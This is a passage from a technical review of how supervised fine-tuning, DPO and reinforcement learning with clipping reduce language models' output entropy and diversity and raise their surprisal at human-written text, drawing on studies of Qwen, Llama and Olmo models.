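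A blog summary of Cui and colleagues' *The Entropy Mechanism* (2025) describes runs on eleven open models from four families, with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. Entropy then continued to fall towards zero. Cui and colleagues fit the relation as R = −a·e^H + b, where R is performance and H is entropy, and conclude that models trade entropy for performance. Their remedies restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, according to *Recipe* (2025), a guide in the documentation of the verl training library, one remedy kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which ordinary GRPO flattened out. Average scores also rose, from 45.8 to 52.2 for the larger model. Restricting updates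 on those tokens largely prevented the entropy collapse, which supports the covariance account.

Other experiments also weaken the idea that a model must lose entropy to perform better. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Entropy fell sharply, recovered and then hovered around that level, and accuracy on a competition test ended higher than without the bonus. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a method that drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet 3B and 7B models trained with it scored 61% and 71% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. A model's test scores are therefore a poor guide to its entropy.

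Jin and colleagues also found that after GRPO, the model gave higher average probabilities per token to its incorrect answers as well as its correct ones. Entropy fell on the prompts too, which the model had not written, and it fell more on mathematics prompts than on prompts from other fields. Since training can lower entropy on text the model only reads, the reading-entropy gap widens only if entropy falls further on the model's own text.

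### Clipping

GRPO usually makes more than one update from the same batch of samples, and uses *clipping* to keep the model from moving too far. Clipping stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction since sampling, and stops penalizing it once its probability has fallen too far. The limit is usually 20% in both directions.

The upper limit mainly affects rare tokens. A token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, whereas a token at 90% would have to reach 108%, so clipping never restricts it. Rewarding rare tokens raises entropy, so limiting how far their probability can rise lowers it. The lower limit raises entropy, because it protects a rare token from further penalties once it has fallen from 1% to 0.8%. Experiments in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) agree with this. They isolated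 updates to tokens above 70% and below 30%. Raising the likely tokens or lowering the unlikely ones reduced entropy, and the opposite updates increased it.

Training on random rewards isolates the effect of clipping. If a coin toss decides which answers are "correct", advantage has no correlation with probability, and the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, point out that entropy changes anyway, because the formula leaves out clipping. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards and found that entropy fell under the usual clipping limits, because the upper limit had the stronger effect. Entropy also fell in Llama and Olmo models. When they removed only the upper limit, entropy rose.

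Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one ordinary update, made four copies of the whole training state, and changed only the clipping in the second update. The lower clipping limit raised entropy by about 0.0005 nats, and the upper limit reduced it by about 0.0016. These changes are tiny, but they recur over hundreds of training steps.

Clipping's effect on entropy depends on the shape of the model's distributions. Park and colleagues found no consistent effect in a randomly initialized model, whose predictions are close to uniform. Trained models' predictions are far from uniform. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before reinforcement learning, and at 86% after 360 steps.

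Real rewards also narrow the distribution. With the upper clipping limit removed, entropy rose under random rewards in the 1.5B model but fell under real rewards in the 3B model, although the comparison is inexact because the models differ. Clipping and rewards therefore both affect entropy, and neither effect is a fixed property of reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues turned a collapse in entropy into an increase just by raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. In their experiments, making more updates per batch amplified whichever trend the limits had set. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports an equally sharp effect from the lower limit. Entropy rose throughout training when the limit was 0.1 and fell almost to zero when it was 0.2 or more.

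### Why collapse is hard to reverse

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that entropy collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse. The model constantly samples likely tokens during training, and rewarding them concentrates the distribution further. Raising entropy usually requires rewarding an unlikely token, which the model rarely samples.

For the distribution with one token at 97% and three at 1% each, Wang and colleagues' formula implies that rewarding a rare token raises entropy about 32 times as much as rewarding the common one lowers it. The rare tokens together come up 3% of the time, so the two effects cancel exactly on average if the rewards are random. The arithmetic alone therefore does not lower entropy. The difficulty is that a rare token cannot earn a reward, however good it is, unless it is sampled. In eight draws there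 is a 78% chance of seeing no rare token, and that chance rises above 99% if the rare tokens' combined probability falls to 0.1%.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with models including Qwen2.5-7B, support the mechanism more directly than the claim about reversal. Their first-order score for each update tracked the entropy changes they measured. When they kept only the updates that should raise entropy, entropy held steady or grew, but the model learned less. When they kept only the other updates, the model improved quickly at first, but its entropy collapsed rapidly. Petrenko and colleagues came closer to testing recovery by training Qwen-3-8B on mathematics and then on a tool-using task, or in the reverse order. Models that had collapsed under GRPO did markedly worse in the second stage than models that had kept their entropy. A collapse is not permanent, though, since the entropy bonus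 in Jin and colleagues' run brought entropy back up after a steep fall.

### Numerical precision

Some reported entropy collapse may have come from rounding. Many training programs store a model's outputs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding log probabilities to this format makes the computed ratio of a token's new probability to its old one too large on average. Tokens then reach the upper clipping limit too early and the lower limit too late, and both errors reduce entropy.

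The rounding changed the clipping outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, yet it reversed the direction in which entropy moved. DAPO, a variant of GRPO with an upper clipping limit of 0.28, should preserve entropy, but entropy collapsed on Qwen-3-8B. When Petrenko and colleagues kept the outputs in full precision and switched training to float16, a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose rapidly. They suggest that some earlier reports of collapse reflect the software more than the algorithm. This is unlikely to account for every case, because it does not explain why the same clipping change has opposite effects at the upper and lower limits, and GRPO still lost entropy in three of their four settings.

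The changes below are from the starting model to the best checkpoint, on a tool-using benchmark and competition mathematics. RLOO is strictly on-policy and uses each batch once. GSPO clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

| Algorithm | 8B, tools | 32B, tools | 8B, mathematics | 32B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +4% | −36% | −29% | +28% |
| GRPO | −64% | −57% | −47% | +40% |
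| GSPO | +2% | −14% | +37% | not reported |
| DAPO | +40% | +298% | +158% | +519% |

In the first three columns, the strictly on-policy method lost less entropy than GRPO, which reused its samples. This is some evidence against the view that on-policy training is what narrows models. However, Petrenko and colleagues found the opposite on the older Qwen 2.5 32B, where RLOO collapsed quickly and GRPO-like training did not. Best checkpoints can also come early in training, and over the full run GRPO removed nearly 90% of the entropy.

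The figures for the 8B model on the tool task imply a starting entropy of about 0.14 nats per token. Even if entropy fell to zero, the greater predictability of the model's own text could widen the gap by only that much. A larger increase would have to come from inserted text becoming more surprising, which none of these training curves measure.

### Direct preference optimization

For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the DPO loss is

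−ln σ(β [ln π(w)/π_ref(w) − ln π(l)/π_ref(l)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms in brackets. If the preferred answer's surprisal rises from 50 to 55 nats while the rejected answer's rises from 50 to 70, the loss falls, although the model is now less likely to write either one. Researchers call a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*.

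Whether it happens depends on the gradients, which describe how each parameter affects an answer's log probability. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients for the two answers. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, so the preferred answer's log probability changes in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l.

This is negative if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is long enough. For example, if g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the preferred answer falls by 0.6 units and the rejected one by 2.4. Two answers that share most of their wording and structure are likely to have similar gradients. Unlikely tokens also tend to have longer gradients than likely ones, so the risk of the preferred answer falling is probably greatest when the rejected answer is less probable than the preferred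 one.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that if the gradients of all sampled answers are similar and those of the incorrect answers are large enough, a single update lowers the probability of every sampled answer, including the correct ones.

Most of the lost probability goes to whatever was already likely. In the distribution with one token at 97% and three at 1%, suppose the rejected answer contains one of the rare tokens. A small step against that token (of size 0.1) raises its surprisal by about 0.19 nats. The surprisal of the other two rare tokens also rises, by 0.09 nats each, although they appear in neither answer. Only the common token becomes more likely. This is the *squeezing effect*, and it follows from the same softmax arithmetic that Wang and colleagues use for reinforcement learning. (Softmax turns a model's raw scores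 into probabilities.) A person's unusual word could therefore become more surprising to the model because training penalized a different unusual word.

A policy-gradient update can penalize a rare token only when the model samples it, but DPO penalizes the same rejected answers on every pass, even after the model has practically stopped producing anything like them. The penalty weakens as training widens the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, but it never reaches zero. Because the answer pairs are fixed, DPO is off-policy even if the SFT model wrote both answers, so on-policy training can't explain any narrowing it causes.

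With unlimited, representative comparisons, DPO has the same optimum as reward training with a KL penalty, and the surprisal of each answer would change by ln Z − r/β. A finite set of pairs constrains the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, but it does little to constrain the probability of everything else, including most human text.

### Predictions

The table lists the predictions from these arguments, relative to the model before the stage in question. The "teacher" is the model that wrote the SFT answers or, for DPO, the preferred answers. "Another assistant" is a chat model that supplied no training text. Entries marked "derived" follow from the mathematics under the assumptions above, such as reaching the optimum. Entries marked "conjecture" are guesses about how real texts and rewards behave.

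| Method | Output entropy | Gap for human text | Gap for the teacher's text | Gap for another assistant's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on many varied human answers | moves to the source's level (derived) | closes for similar text (derived) | no teacher | small or negative (conjecture) |
| SFT on few human answers, many passes | falls on the training prompts (derived); falls elsewhere (conjecture) | widens for new answers to those prompts (derived) | no teacher | widens (conjecture) |
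| SFT on one teacher model | moves to the teacher's level (derived) | becomes the teacher's own gap (derived) | closes (derived) | becomes the teacher's own gap (derived); usually small (conjecture) |
| Reward with KL penalty | falls if likely answers earn more, at first rises if rare ones do (derived) | grows with the shortfall in reward (derived); widens under learned rewards (conjecture) | widens if SFT had matched the teacher and entropy does not rise (derived) | changes less than for human text (conjecture) |
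| RLVR with the usual clipping | falls if likely answers earn more or clipping dominates (derived) | widens, mostly on unusual wording (conjecture) | widens (conjecture) | widens less if its training was similar (conjecture) |
| DPO on fixed pairs | falls (conjecture) | widens (conjecture) | can move either way (derived) | narrows if it writes like the preferred answers (conjecture) |

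## Output diversity measured stage by stage

Researchers can find out when a model's answers became less varied by sampling several answers to each prompt at successive checkpoints and comparing them. In an early study of this kind, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF models gave less varied answers than SFT models, both across repeated samples for one prompt and across different prompts. Comparing SFT with RLHF doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model's answers, or whether different demonstrations would have changed the result. Later studies also test the base model and measure DPO separately from reinforcement learning, and one of them compares two sets of SFT data.

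### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues sampled from 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model. Six come from two lines of models, Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Each line has a checkpoint after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The 15 tasks cover summarization, code, mathematics, factual questions, instruction following, stories and open-ended or contested questions, mostly with 500 prompts each. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6, using only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. They removed the reasoning before comparing the final answers.

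*Semantic diversity*, their main measure of variety in meaning, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the numerical representations of two answers. It is close to 0 when all the answers mean nearly the same thing. It averaged 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. A second score, computed from the same cosines, gives the effective number of distinct answers out of 16, which fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

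The next table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of diversity occurred during SFT. Every task lost diversity, from 45% on an instruction-following test to 80% on one-sentence news summaries. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the line's two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, write similar answers because their training is related, and that a model trained to imitate them learns their narrow mix of answers.

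### The same method with different data

The Instruct line's figure of −38 compares Instruct-SFT with the base model, but Instruct-SFT starts from Think-SFT, which had already fallen to 38% of the base model's semantic diversity. Instruct-SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. Diversity then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning.

The data for that stage had 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from a wider range of sources including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Some of the added diversity came from wrong answers, since Instruct-SFT solved fewer mathematics problems than Think-SFT. But diversity also rose among correct answers alone, from 0.060 to 0.098 on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and from 0.051 to 0.110 on a harder algebra set. SFT therefore reduced diversity with one dataset and increased it with another, which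 is good evidence for the paper's main conclusion that the loss depends on the composition of the data and not on the method alone.

The comparison is weaker evidence about which feature of the data matters, because the two datasets differ in the number and choice of teachers, the presence of reasoning and the kinds of task. Retraining a model whose output has already narrowed may also work differently from training a base model. Karouzos and colleagues sensibly advise developers who want varied output to use many teachers, but testing this advice would require training copies of the base model on datasets that differ only in the number of teachers.

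DPO lowered output diversity by 23 points in the Instruct line, or 37% of what remained after SFT, but by only 4 points in the Think line, or about 11% of what remained. The authors attribute the smaller drop to Think having little left to lose, but this can't fully explain it, because the drop was also proportionally smaller. The two lines also used different preference pairs. For Instruct, the developers added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

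DPO removed different kinds of variety from the Instruct line depending on the task. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, a GPT-4.1-mini judge rated Instruct-SFT's summaries above the reference summaries only 20% of the time. After DPO the figure was 95%, while semantic diversity fell from 0.223 to 0.075. Much of the lost variety may have been bad summaries. On the algebra problems, however, accuracy fell from 56% to 51%, and diversity among correct answers fell from 0.110 to 0.067.

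The two lines finished at 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as a common floor, with data affecting when and how sharply a model's output narrows but hardly affecting how narrow it ends up. However, both lines went through the same first round of SFT and ended with the same kind of reinforcement learning, so their agreement is weak evidence about models with a different training history.

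### Wrong answers

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, and few people would object to losing that variety. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, because its correct answers agreed with each other while its errors were scattered. Voting raised the finished Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, since its 16 answers were nearly always the same.

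Output diversity can fall because a model makes fewer errors or because its correct answers become more alike. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues recomputed semantic diversity on correct answers only, for six tasks with automatic checks. They estimate that about 83% of the diversity loss remained among correct answers on the instruction-following test, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems (MBPP) and under 10% on another (HumanEval).

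*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, by Shypula and colleagues (2025), counts diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, had less varied wording and sentence structure. But according to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the results, they had more diversity among outputs that met the threshold. A ranking of training methods by diversity can therefore reverse depending on whether it includes outputs below the threshold.

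Stories and contested opinions cannot be filtered by correctness, yet their loss of diversity was among the largest. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial subjects, the finished Think model kept 22% of the base model's semantic diversity. The change was milder on a second measure, in which a classifier judged whether pairs of answers agreed with or contradicted each other, on a scale where 1 is neutral and higher values mean more contradiction. The base model scored 1.09 and the finished Think model 1.04. The answers had become much more alike in subject and phrasing, but they still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed. The measure cannot show whether this reflects a real range of opinions or simple inconsistency.

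### Weights or format

The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, which might itself make their final answers more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by prefilling each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 points but semantic diversity stayed at 0.05. Most other tasks gave a similar result, and they conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights.

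They also state that diversity did not recover on any task, but their figures for summarization show otherwise. On summaries of Reddit posts, removing the reasoning doubled the finished Think model's semantic diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, with the judge preferring them to the references 12.5% of the time, down from 38%. Their conclusion holds for mathematics and most open-ended questions but remains unclear for summarization.

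### Reinforcement learning without SFT

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity on average. This is weak evidence against the view that reinforcement learning is what narrows models, because most of these models had not changed much in other respects either. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, against the base model's 56%, and the judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. A more effective training run might affect diversity differently.

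One of the six, a version trained for longer on programming tasks, did change a great deal, and its share of correct HumanEval answers rose from 18% to 66%. Its semantic diversity over all answers was 0.439, slightly above the base model's 0.411, but among correct answers it was 0.071, against 0.123 for the base model. The high overall figure came largely from failed answers that were very different from the correct ones. Reinforcement learning may well have narrowed the range of this model's solutions without lowering its overall diversity score.

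The kind of reward also made some difference. Models rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while models rewarded for writing working code kept 88%. More than half of this gap comes from a single task, predicting what code does, on which the models trained to follow format instructions became about twice as diverse as the base model.

Reinforcement learning after SFT and DPO had small average effects on diversity. It restored 4 points in the Think line, mainly on summarization, code and instruction following, and removed 5 in the Instruct line. More than half of the Instruct drop came from GSM8K, where diversity fell by 37 points after DPO had raised it by 21. A reward that accepts only one correct number could plausibly push a model toward one standard solution.

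### Progressive conditional surprise in OLMo 2

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) measured diversity in an older model family without comparing answers in pairs, in *I've Seen How This Goes*. They gave a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, ten answers to the same prompt in sequence and recorded how surprising each one was given the earlier ones. Surprise falls over the sequence if the answers resemble each other and stays high if they are unrelated. They call this measure *progressive conditional surprise* and average it over many random orders so that it doesn't depend on which answer comes last.

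Random characters would also stay surprising, so the final score includes a term for plausibility:

D = C × a₁₀, with C = 2^(−h).

Here a₁₀ is the surprise of the tenth answer after the other nine, in bits per byte of text, and h is the average surprise of each answer read alone. Suppose h is 1 bit per byte, so that C is 0.5. If a₁₀ is 0.6, D is 0.30. If the ten answers are near-copies and a₁₀ is 0.1, D is 0.05. On sets of human-written continuations with known high or low diversity, a threshold on D classified up to 85% of the sets correctly, compared with 90% for the best measure based on sentence meaning.

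The researchers sampled ten answers per prompt from the four checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B at temperature 1, with no cut-off on unlikely tokens. They used 200 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and 100 from NoveltyBench, which was designed to test variety. Longer answers are easier to predict per byte, so the researchers cut all answers to a prompt to the same length. They discarded 111 of the 300 prompts because this left less than 50 bytes.

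| Checkpoint | D on AlpacaEval | D on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Khoriaty and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses: the base model would score above the SFT model, the SFT model above the DPO model, and the base model above the final one. All three held on both prompt sets, and again when the researchers scored every prompt at full length. They made no prediction about how DPO would compare with RLVR, and the two differed by only about 1–2% of the base model's score.

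The largest fall in OLMo 2 also comes at SFT, though some of it may have other causes. The base model received the bare prompt, while the later checkpoints received it inside a chat template, and Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which templates themselves reduced diversity. Incoherent answers can also raise the diversity score. On artificial test sets, a mixture of coherent and incoherent answers scored 0.41, against 0.19 for coherent answers of several different kinds and 0.09 for paraphrases. A base model sampled at temperature 1 could easily produce such a mixture, which would inflate its score. The fall from SFT to DPO is less likely to have these causes, because both models used a template and had learned to answer questions.

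In both studies, SFT reduced diversity the most when training began from a base model, DPO reduced it further, and the final reinforcement learning stage changed the average little. This is evidence against the view that most of the loss happens during reinforcement learning, but both model families come from the same developer, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

### Human-written and model-written demonstrations

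Neither study tests the common account's claim about human demonstrations. Models wrote the SFT answers for both lines of Olmo 3, and Khoriaty and colleagues did not vary the SFT data. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model on human-written and on model-written answers to the same prompts, then compare their entropy and diversity. InstructGPT's rising loss on held-out human answers is a reason to doubt that human demonstrations would preserve diversity, at least when training makes many passes over a small set.

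Such a test would have to separate the effect of whether people or models wrote the answers from the effect of how many writers there were, because human datasets usually pool many writers, whereas synthetic ones often come from one or two models.

The number of writers affects the entropy of whole answers much more than the mean entropy per token. If k writers contribute equally, the entropy of their pooled answers to a prompt is at most their average entropy plus ln k. Two teachers can therefore add at most 0.69 nats per answer, and 40 contractors at most 3.69. Averaged over a 200-token answer, these limits are 0.003 and 0.018 nats per token. Adding writers hardly raises the mean token entropy unless the new writers are individually less predictable.

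Sampled diversity responds to the number of writers very differently than output entropy does. In the extreme case where each writer always gives one fixed answer, 16 samples from a model that has learned the pool perfectly contain at most two distinct answers if the pool has two writers, and about 13 if it has 40. A dataset with many human writers could produce a model whose answers vary widely from sample to sample, even though its output entropy is close to that of a model trained on two writers.

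### Why samples do not determine entropy or surprisal

The wording scores in these studies show that the diversity of sampled text only loosely follows the underlying probabilities. For stories, Karouzos and colleagues' score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In OLMo 2, the same kind of wording score fell along with the other measures. Temperature may explain part of the disagreement, since base models tend to become repetitive at low temperatures. But when Karouzos and colleagues sampled the Olmo 3 base model at temperature 1 (with a tighter cut-off on unlikely tokens), its wording score for stories reached only 0.36. The same check raised its semantic diversity from 0.32 to 0.37, so temperature does not explain the large losses after SFT.

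In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, full reinforcement learning runs with GRPO removed almost 90% of output entropy. Karouzos and colleagues found that the RL-Zero models, trained with a variant of GRPO and no KL penalty, kept 93% of semantic diversity. The variant may have prevented a collapse in entropy, or entropy may have collapsed while the answers stayed different in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure token entropy, so their results don't show which happened.

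*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue at each step, and reports that alignment training lowers it. The factor also falls as an answer gets longer, so a model that reasons at length reaches its conclusion in a more predictable stretch of text. The paper hypothesizes that alignment mostly steers a model towards opening words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable continuations that the base model already had. In support, it reports that giving a base model such words also lowers its branching factor. If this is right, a few opening tokens could account for much of the loss in sampled diversity, and a base model might become nearly as predictable as an aligned one when given those tokens.

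Samples are even less informative about inserted text, because a person may choose words that the model would almost never produce. Suppose a word has a probability of 1% in one model and 0.01% in another, and more likely words make up 95% of the probability in both. The sampler that Karouzos and colleagues used would never draw the word from either model, so the models could look identical in a comparison of 16 answers. If a person writes the word in the assistant's turn, its surprisal is 4.6 nats under the first model and 9.2 under the second.

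## How surprising human text becomes after post-training

Sampling from a model reveals little about the words it rarely picks, so researchers have to score text that people wrote. Kang and colleagues did this with six open models, comparing each base model with the post-trained version its developer released to see which better simulates a human user. Most researchers simulate users by telling a post-trained model to play a person. For each version, Kang and colleagues calculated the surprisal gap, which is the model's surprisal at a real person's message minus its surprisal at its own attempt at the same message.

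### Six models before and after

The messages come from five collections of English dialogue. People talk to each other on Reddit, to chatbots in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, and to a partner who helps them book services (MultiWOZ) or plan a trip (DialOp). Each model received conversations cut off just before a message written by a person. The researchers used 1,024 of these excerpts each from Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, 807 from MultiWOZ and 306 from DialOp. For each excerpt, the model generated eight candidates for the next message, and the researchers scored the real message and one randomly chosen candidate.

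The paper reports perplexities. The table converts the Reddit results to nats per token, with gaps computed before rounding.

| Model | Human text, base | Human text, tuned | Own text, base | Own text, tuned | Gap, base | Gap, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.58 | 3.14 | 2.96 | 1.94 | −0.38 | +1.21 |
| Mistral 24B | 2.37 | 2.60 | 2.85 | 2.35 | −0.47 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.69 | 3.61 | 2.88 | 1.05 | −0.20 | +2.56 |
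| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.56 | 3.47 | 2.80 | 1.02 | −0.25 | +2.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.67 | 4.87 | 3.15 | 1.33 | −0.47 | +3.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.59 | 4.45 | 3.05 | 1.19 | −0.47 | +3.26 |

The base models predicted real messages slightly better than their own, which Kang and colleagues call near-parity. Every tuned model predicted real messages worse than its own, though the gap was 14 times as large in Qwen3-8B as in Mistral.

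In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap in predictability between the model's own messages and real ones widened by 1.58 nats. The model's own messages became more predictable by 1.02 nats, and the real messages became less predictable by 0.56. In Qwen3-14B, the gap widened by 3.73 nats, with the model's own messages becoming more predictable by 1.86 nats and the real ones less predictable by 1.87. The typical probability of a token in a real message fell by a factor of about 1.7 in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen3.

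Across the six models, the rise in surprisal at the human messages accounts for between 31% and 55% of the widening. Measuring only output entropy would therefore miss a third to a half of the change in most of these models. The human messages are the same in both measurements, so the whole rise in surprisal at them is a rise in KL divergence.

The models' surprisal at their own text also falls far more than reinforcement learning on tool use could explain. The 8B model that Petrenko and colleagues trained on that task started with about 0.14 nats of entropy per token, so its entropy could fall by no more than that. A base model writing casual conversation starts with about 3 nats per token.

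Results on the other four collections were mostly similar to those on Reddit. Real messages became more surprising after post-training in all 30 pairings of a model with a collection, and the model's own messages became less surprising in 29. The exception was Llama on WildChat, where both kinds of message became more surprising and the gap changed only slightly, from −0.63 to −0.59 nats. Mistral's gap also stayed negative on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. The tuned model had a positive gap in the other 27 pairings.

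The base models' gap was negative in 26 of the 30 pairings and reached −0.92 nats for Mistral on WildChat, so "near-parity" is a generous description. Cao and colleagues also found a negative gap in base models and attributed it to accumulated error, but little error can accumulate in a short chat message. Another possible cause is that people paste documents into chatbots or repeat an earlier request with small changes, and both kinds of text are easy to predict. The averages pool all tokens, so a few long messages of this kind would strongly affect them.

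Kang and colleagues do not report their sampling temperature, and a low one would exaggerate the gap. The base models' high surprisal at their own messages suggests that the temperature was not very low, at least for the base models.

### What the tuned models were asked to write

All the human texts in this experiment are user messages. A base model continued a transcript that ended with the user's name or the label "User". A tuned model received the same transcript inside a chat prompt, with an instruction to continue as the user, and wrote the user's message as its own reply. The real messages resemble inserted text because they stand where the model's reply would go, but the model had the unusual task of writing as a user. A careful human answer to a question would probably surprise a tuned model less than a Reddit comment does, because it is closer to what post-training rewards.

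The trip-planning dialogues illustrate why a tuned model playing the user assigns low probability to real messages. In one dialogue, the assistant opened by asking how the user was, and both the person and a base model replied in a few words. A tuned model replied that it was well and immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID, two wishes from the list it had been given. Tuned models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 such wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. A tuned model that gives high probability to immediate requests will give low probability to small talk.

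Qwen3's tuned versions can reason before they answer. Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from generated messages before evaluating them, and the real messages never had any. Some of Qwen3's very high surprisal on human text may therefore come from replies starting without reasoning, since a very improbable first token can considerably raise the average surprisal of a short message.

Post-training can bring what a model does in a conversation closer to what people do, even as its wording becomes less like theirs and its surprisal at their messages rises. For MultiWOZ, the researchers labelled each message by its function, such as giving information, making a request or saying thanks, and compared the model's mix of functions with the human mix. On their scale, where 0 means identical, post-training moved Qwen2.5-14B from 0.175 to 0.119. Its surprisal at the real messages rose from 1.63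 to 3.00 nats.

Surprisal and overall resemblance can also rank two tuned models differently. Kang and colleagues used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how much two collections of texts overlap after a separate model has turned each text into a list of numbers. On WildChat, the tuned Qwen3-14B scored 0.87 and the tuned Mistral scored 0.62. By surprisal, Mistral looks much more human, with a gap of −0.55 nats against Qwen3's +1.35. So a model can write messages that collectively look fairly human and still assign low probability to the actual human message at the point where it occurs.

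### Sharper preferences or different ones

Human text could become more surprising because post-training strengthens the model's existing preferences or because it changes them. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations using behavioural experiments. They assembled Psych-201, a set of written transcripts covering 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, stimuli and responses, such as which key a participant pressed to show whether "seaplane" is an English word. The researchers computed each model's surprisal only on the responses.

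Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, and the base models predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison. The average difference, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores), was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. These effects are small by the usual standards. Most of the responses are choices from a short list after many earlier trials in the same format, which leaves much less room for surprise than an open-ended Reddit comment.

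Binz and colleagues tested the sharpening explanation using accuracy, meaning how often the model's most likely option is the one the participant chose. Sharpening alone doesn't change accuracy, because the most likely option stays the same. In the earlier worked example, cubing the model's probabilities made the source's text more surprising, but accuracy would have stayed at 40%. On the experiments with a fixed set of options, they found that post-trained models were less accurate than base models, in all three families and for every type of post-training.

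This is good evidence that post-training changes which response is most likely under the model, as well as the model's confidence. It doesn't show how much of the extra surprisal each change causes. One could find out by rescoring the human responses with each model at the temperature that fits them best. Uniform sharpening could not explain any extra surprisal that remained.

The authors suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the mistakes and shortcuts that a base model has learned from human writing. Reasoning tasks showed one of the two largest losses, which fits this explanation. The other was in tasks about language, where one would expect a model of human writing to have the greatest advantage.

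The loss has also grown with each Qwen generation. For instruction-tuned models, the average *d* was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. In the Reddit results, post-training likewise raised surprisal at real messages more in Qwen3-14B (1.87 nats) than in Qwen2.5-14B (0.91 nats). The two generations differ in many ways, though, and part of the increase may be because Qwen3 reasons before answering.

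Binz and colleagues ran their main comparison without a chat template, because adding one made even instruction-tuned models worse at predicting people, most of all in the Qwen3 family. The template therefore doesn't explain the difference they found between base and tuned models. It probably does explain some of the rise in Kang and colleagues' figures, since only their tuned models received a chat prompt. That part of the effect is still relevant to inserted text, because the assistant's turn in a real conversation always has a template around it.

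### Clues about the responsible stage

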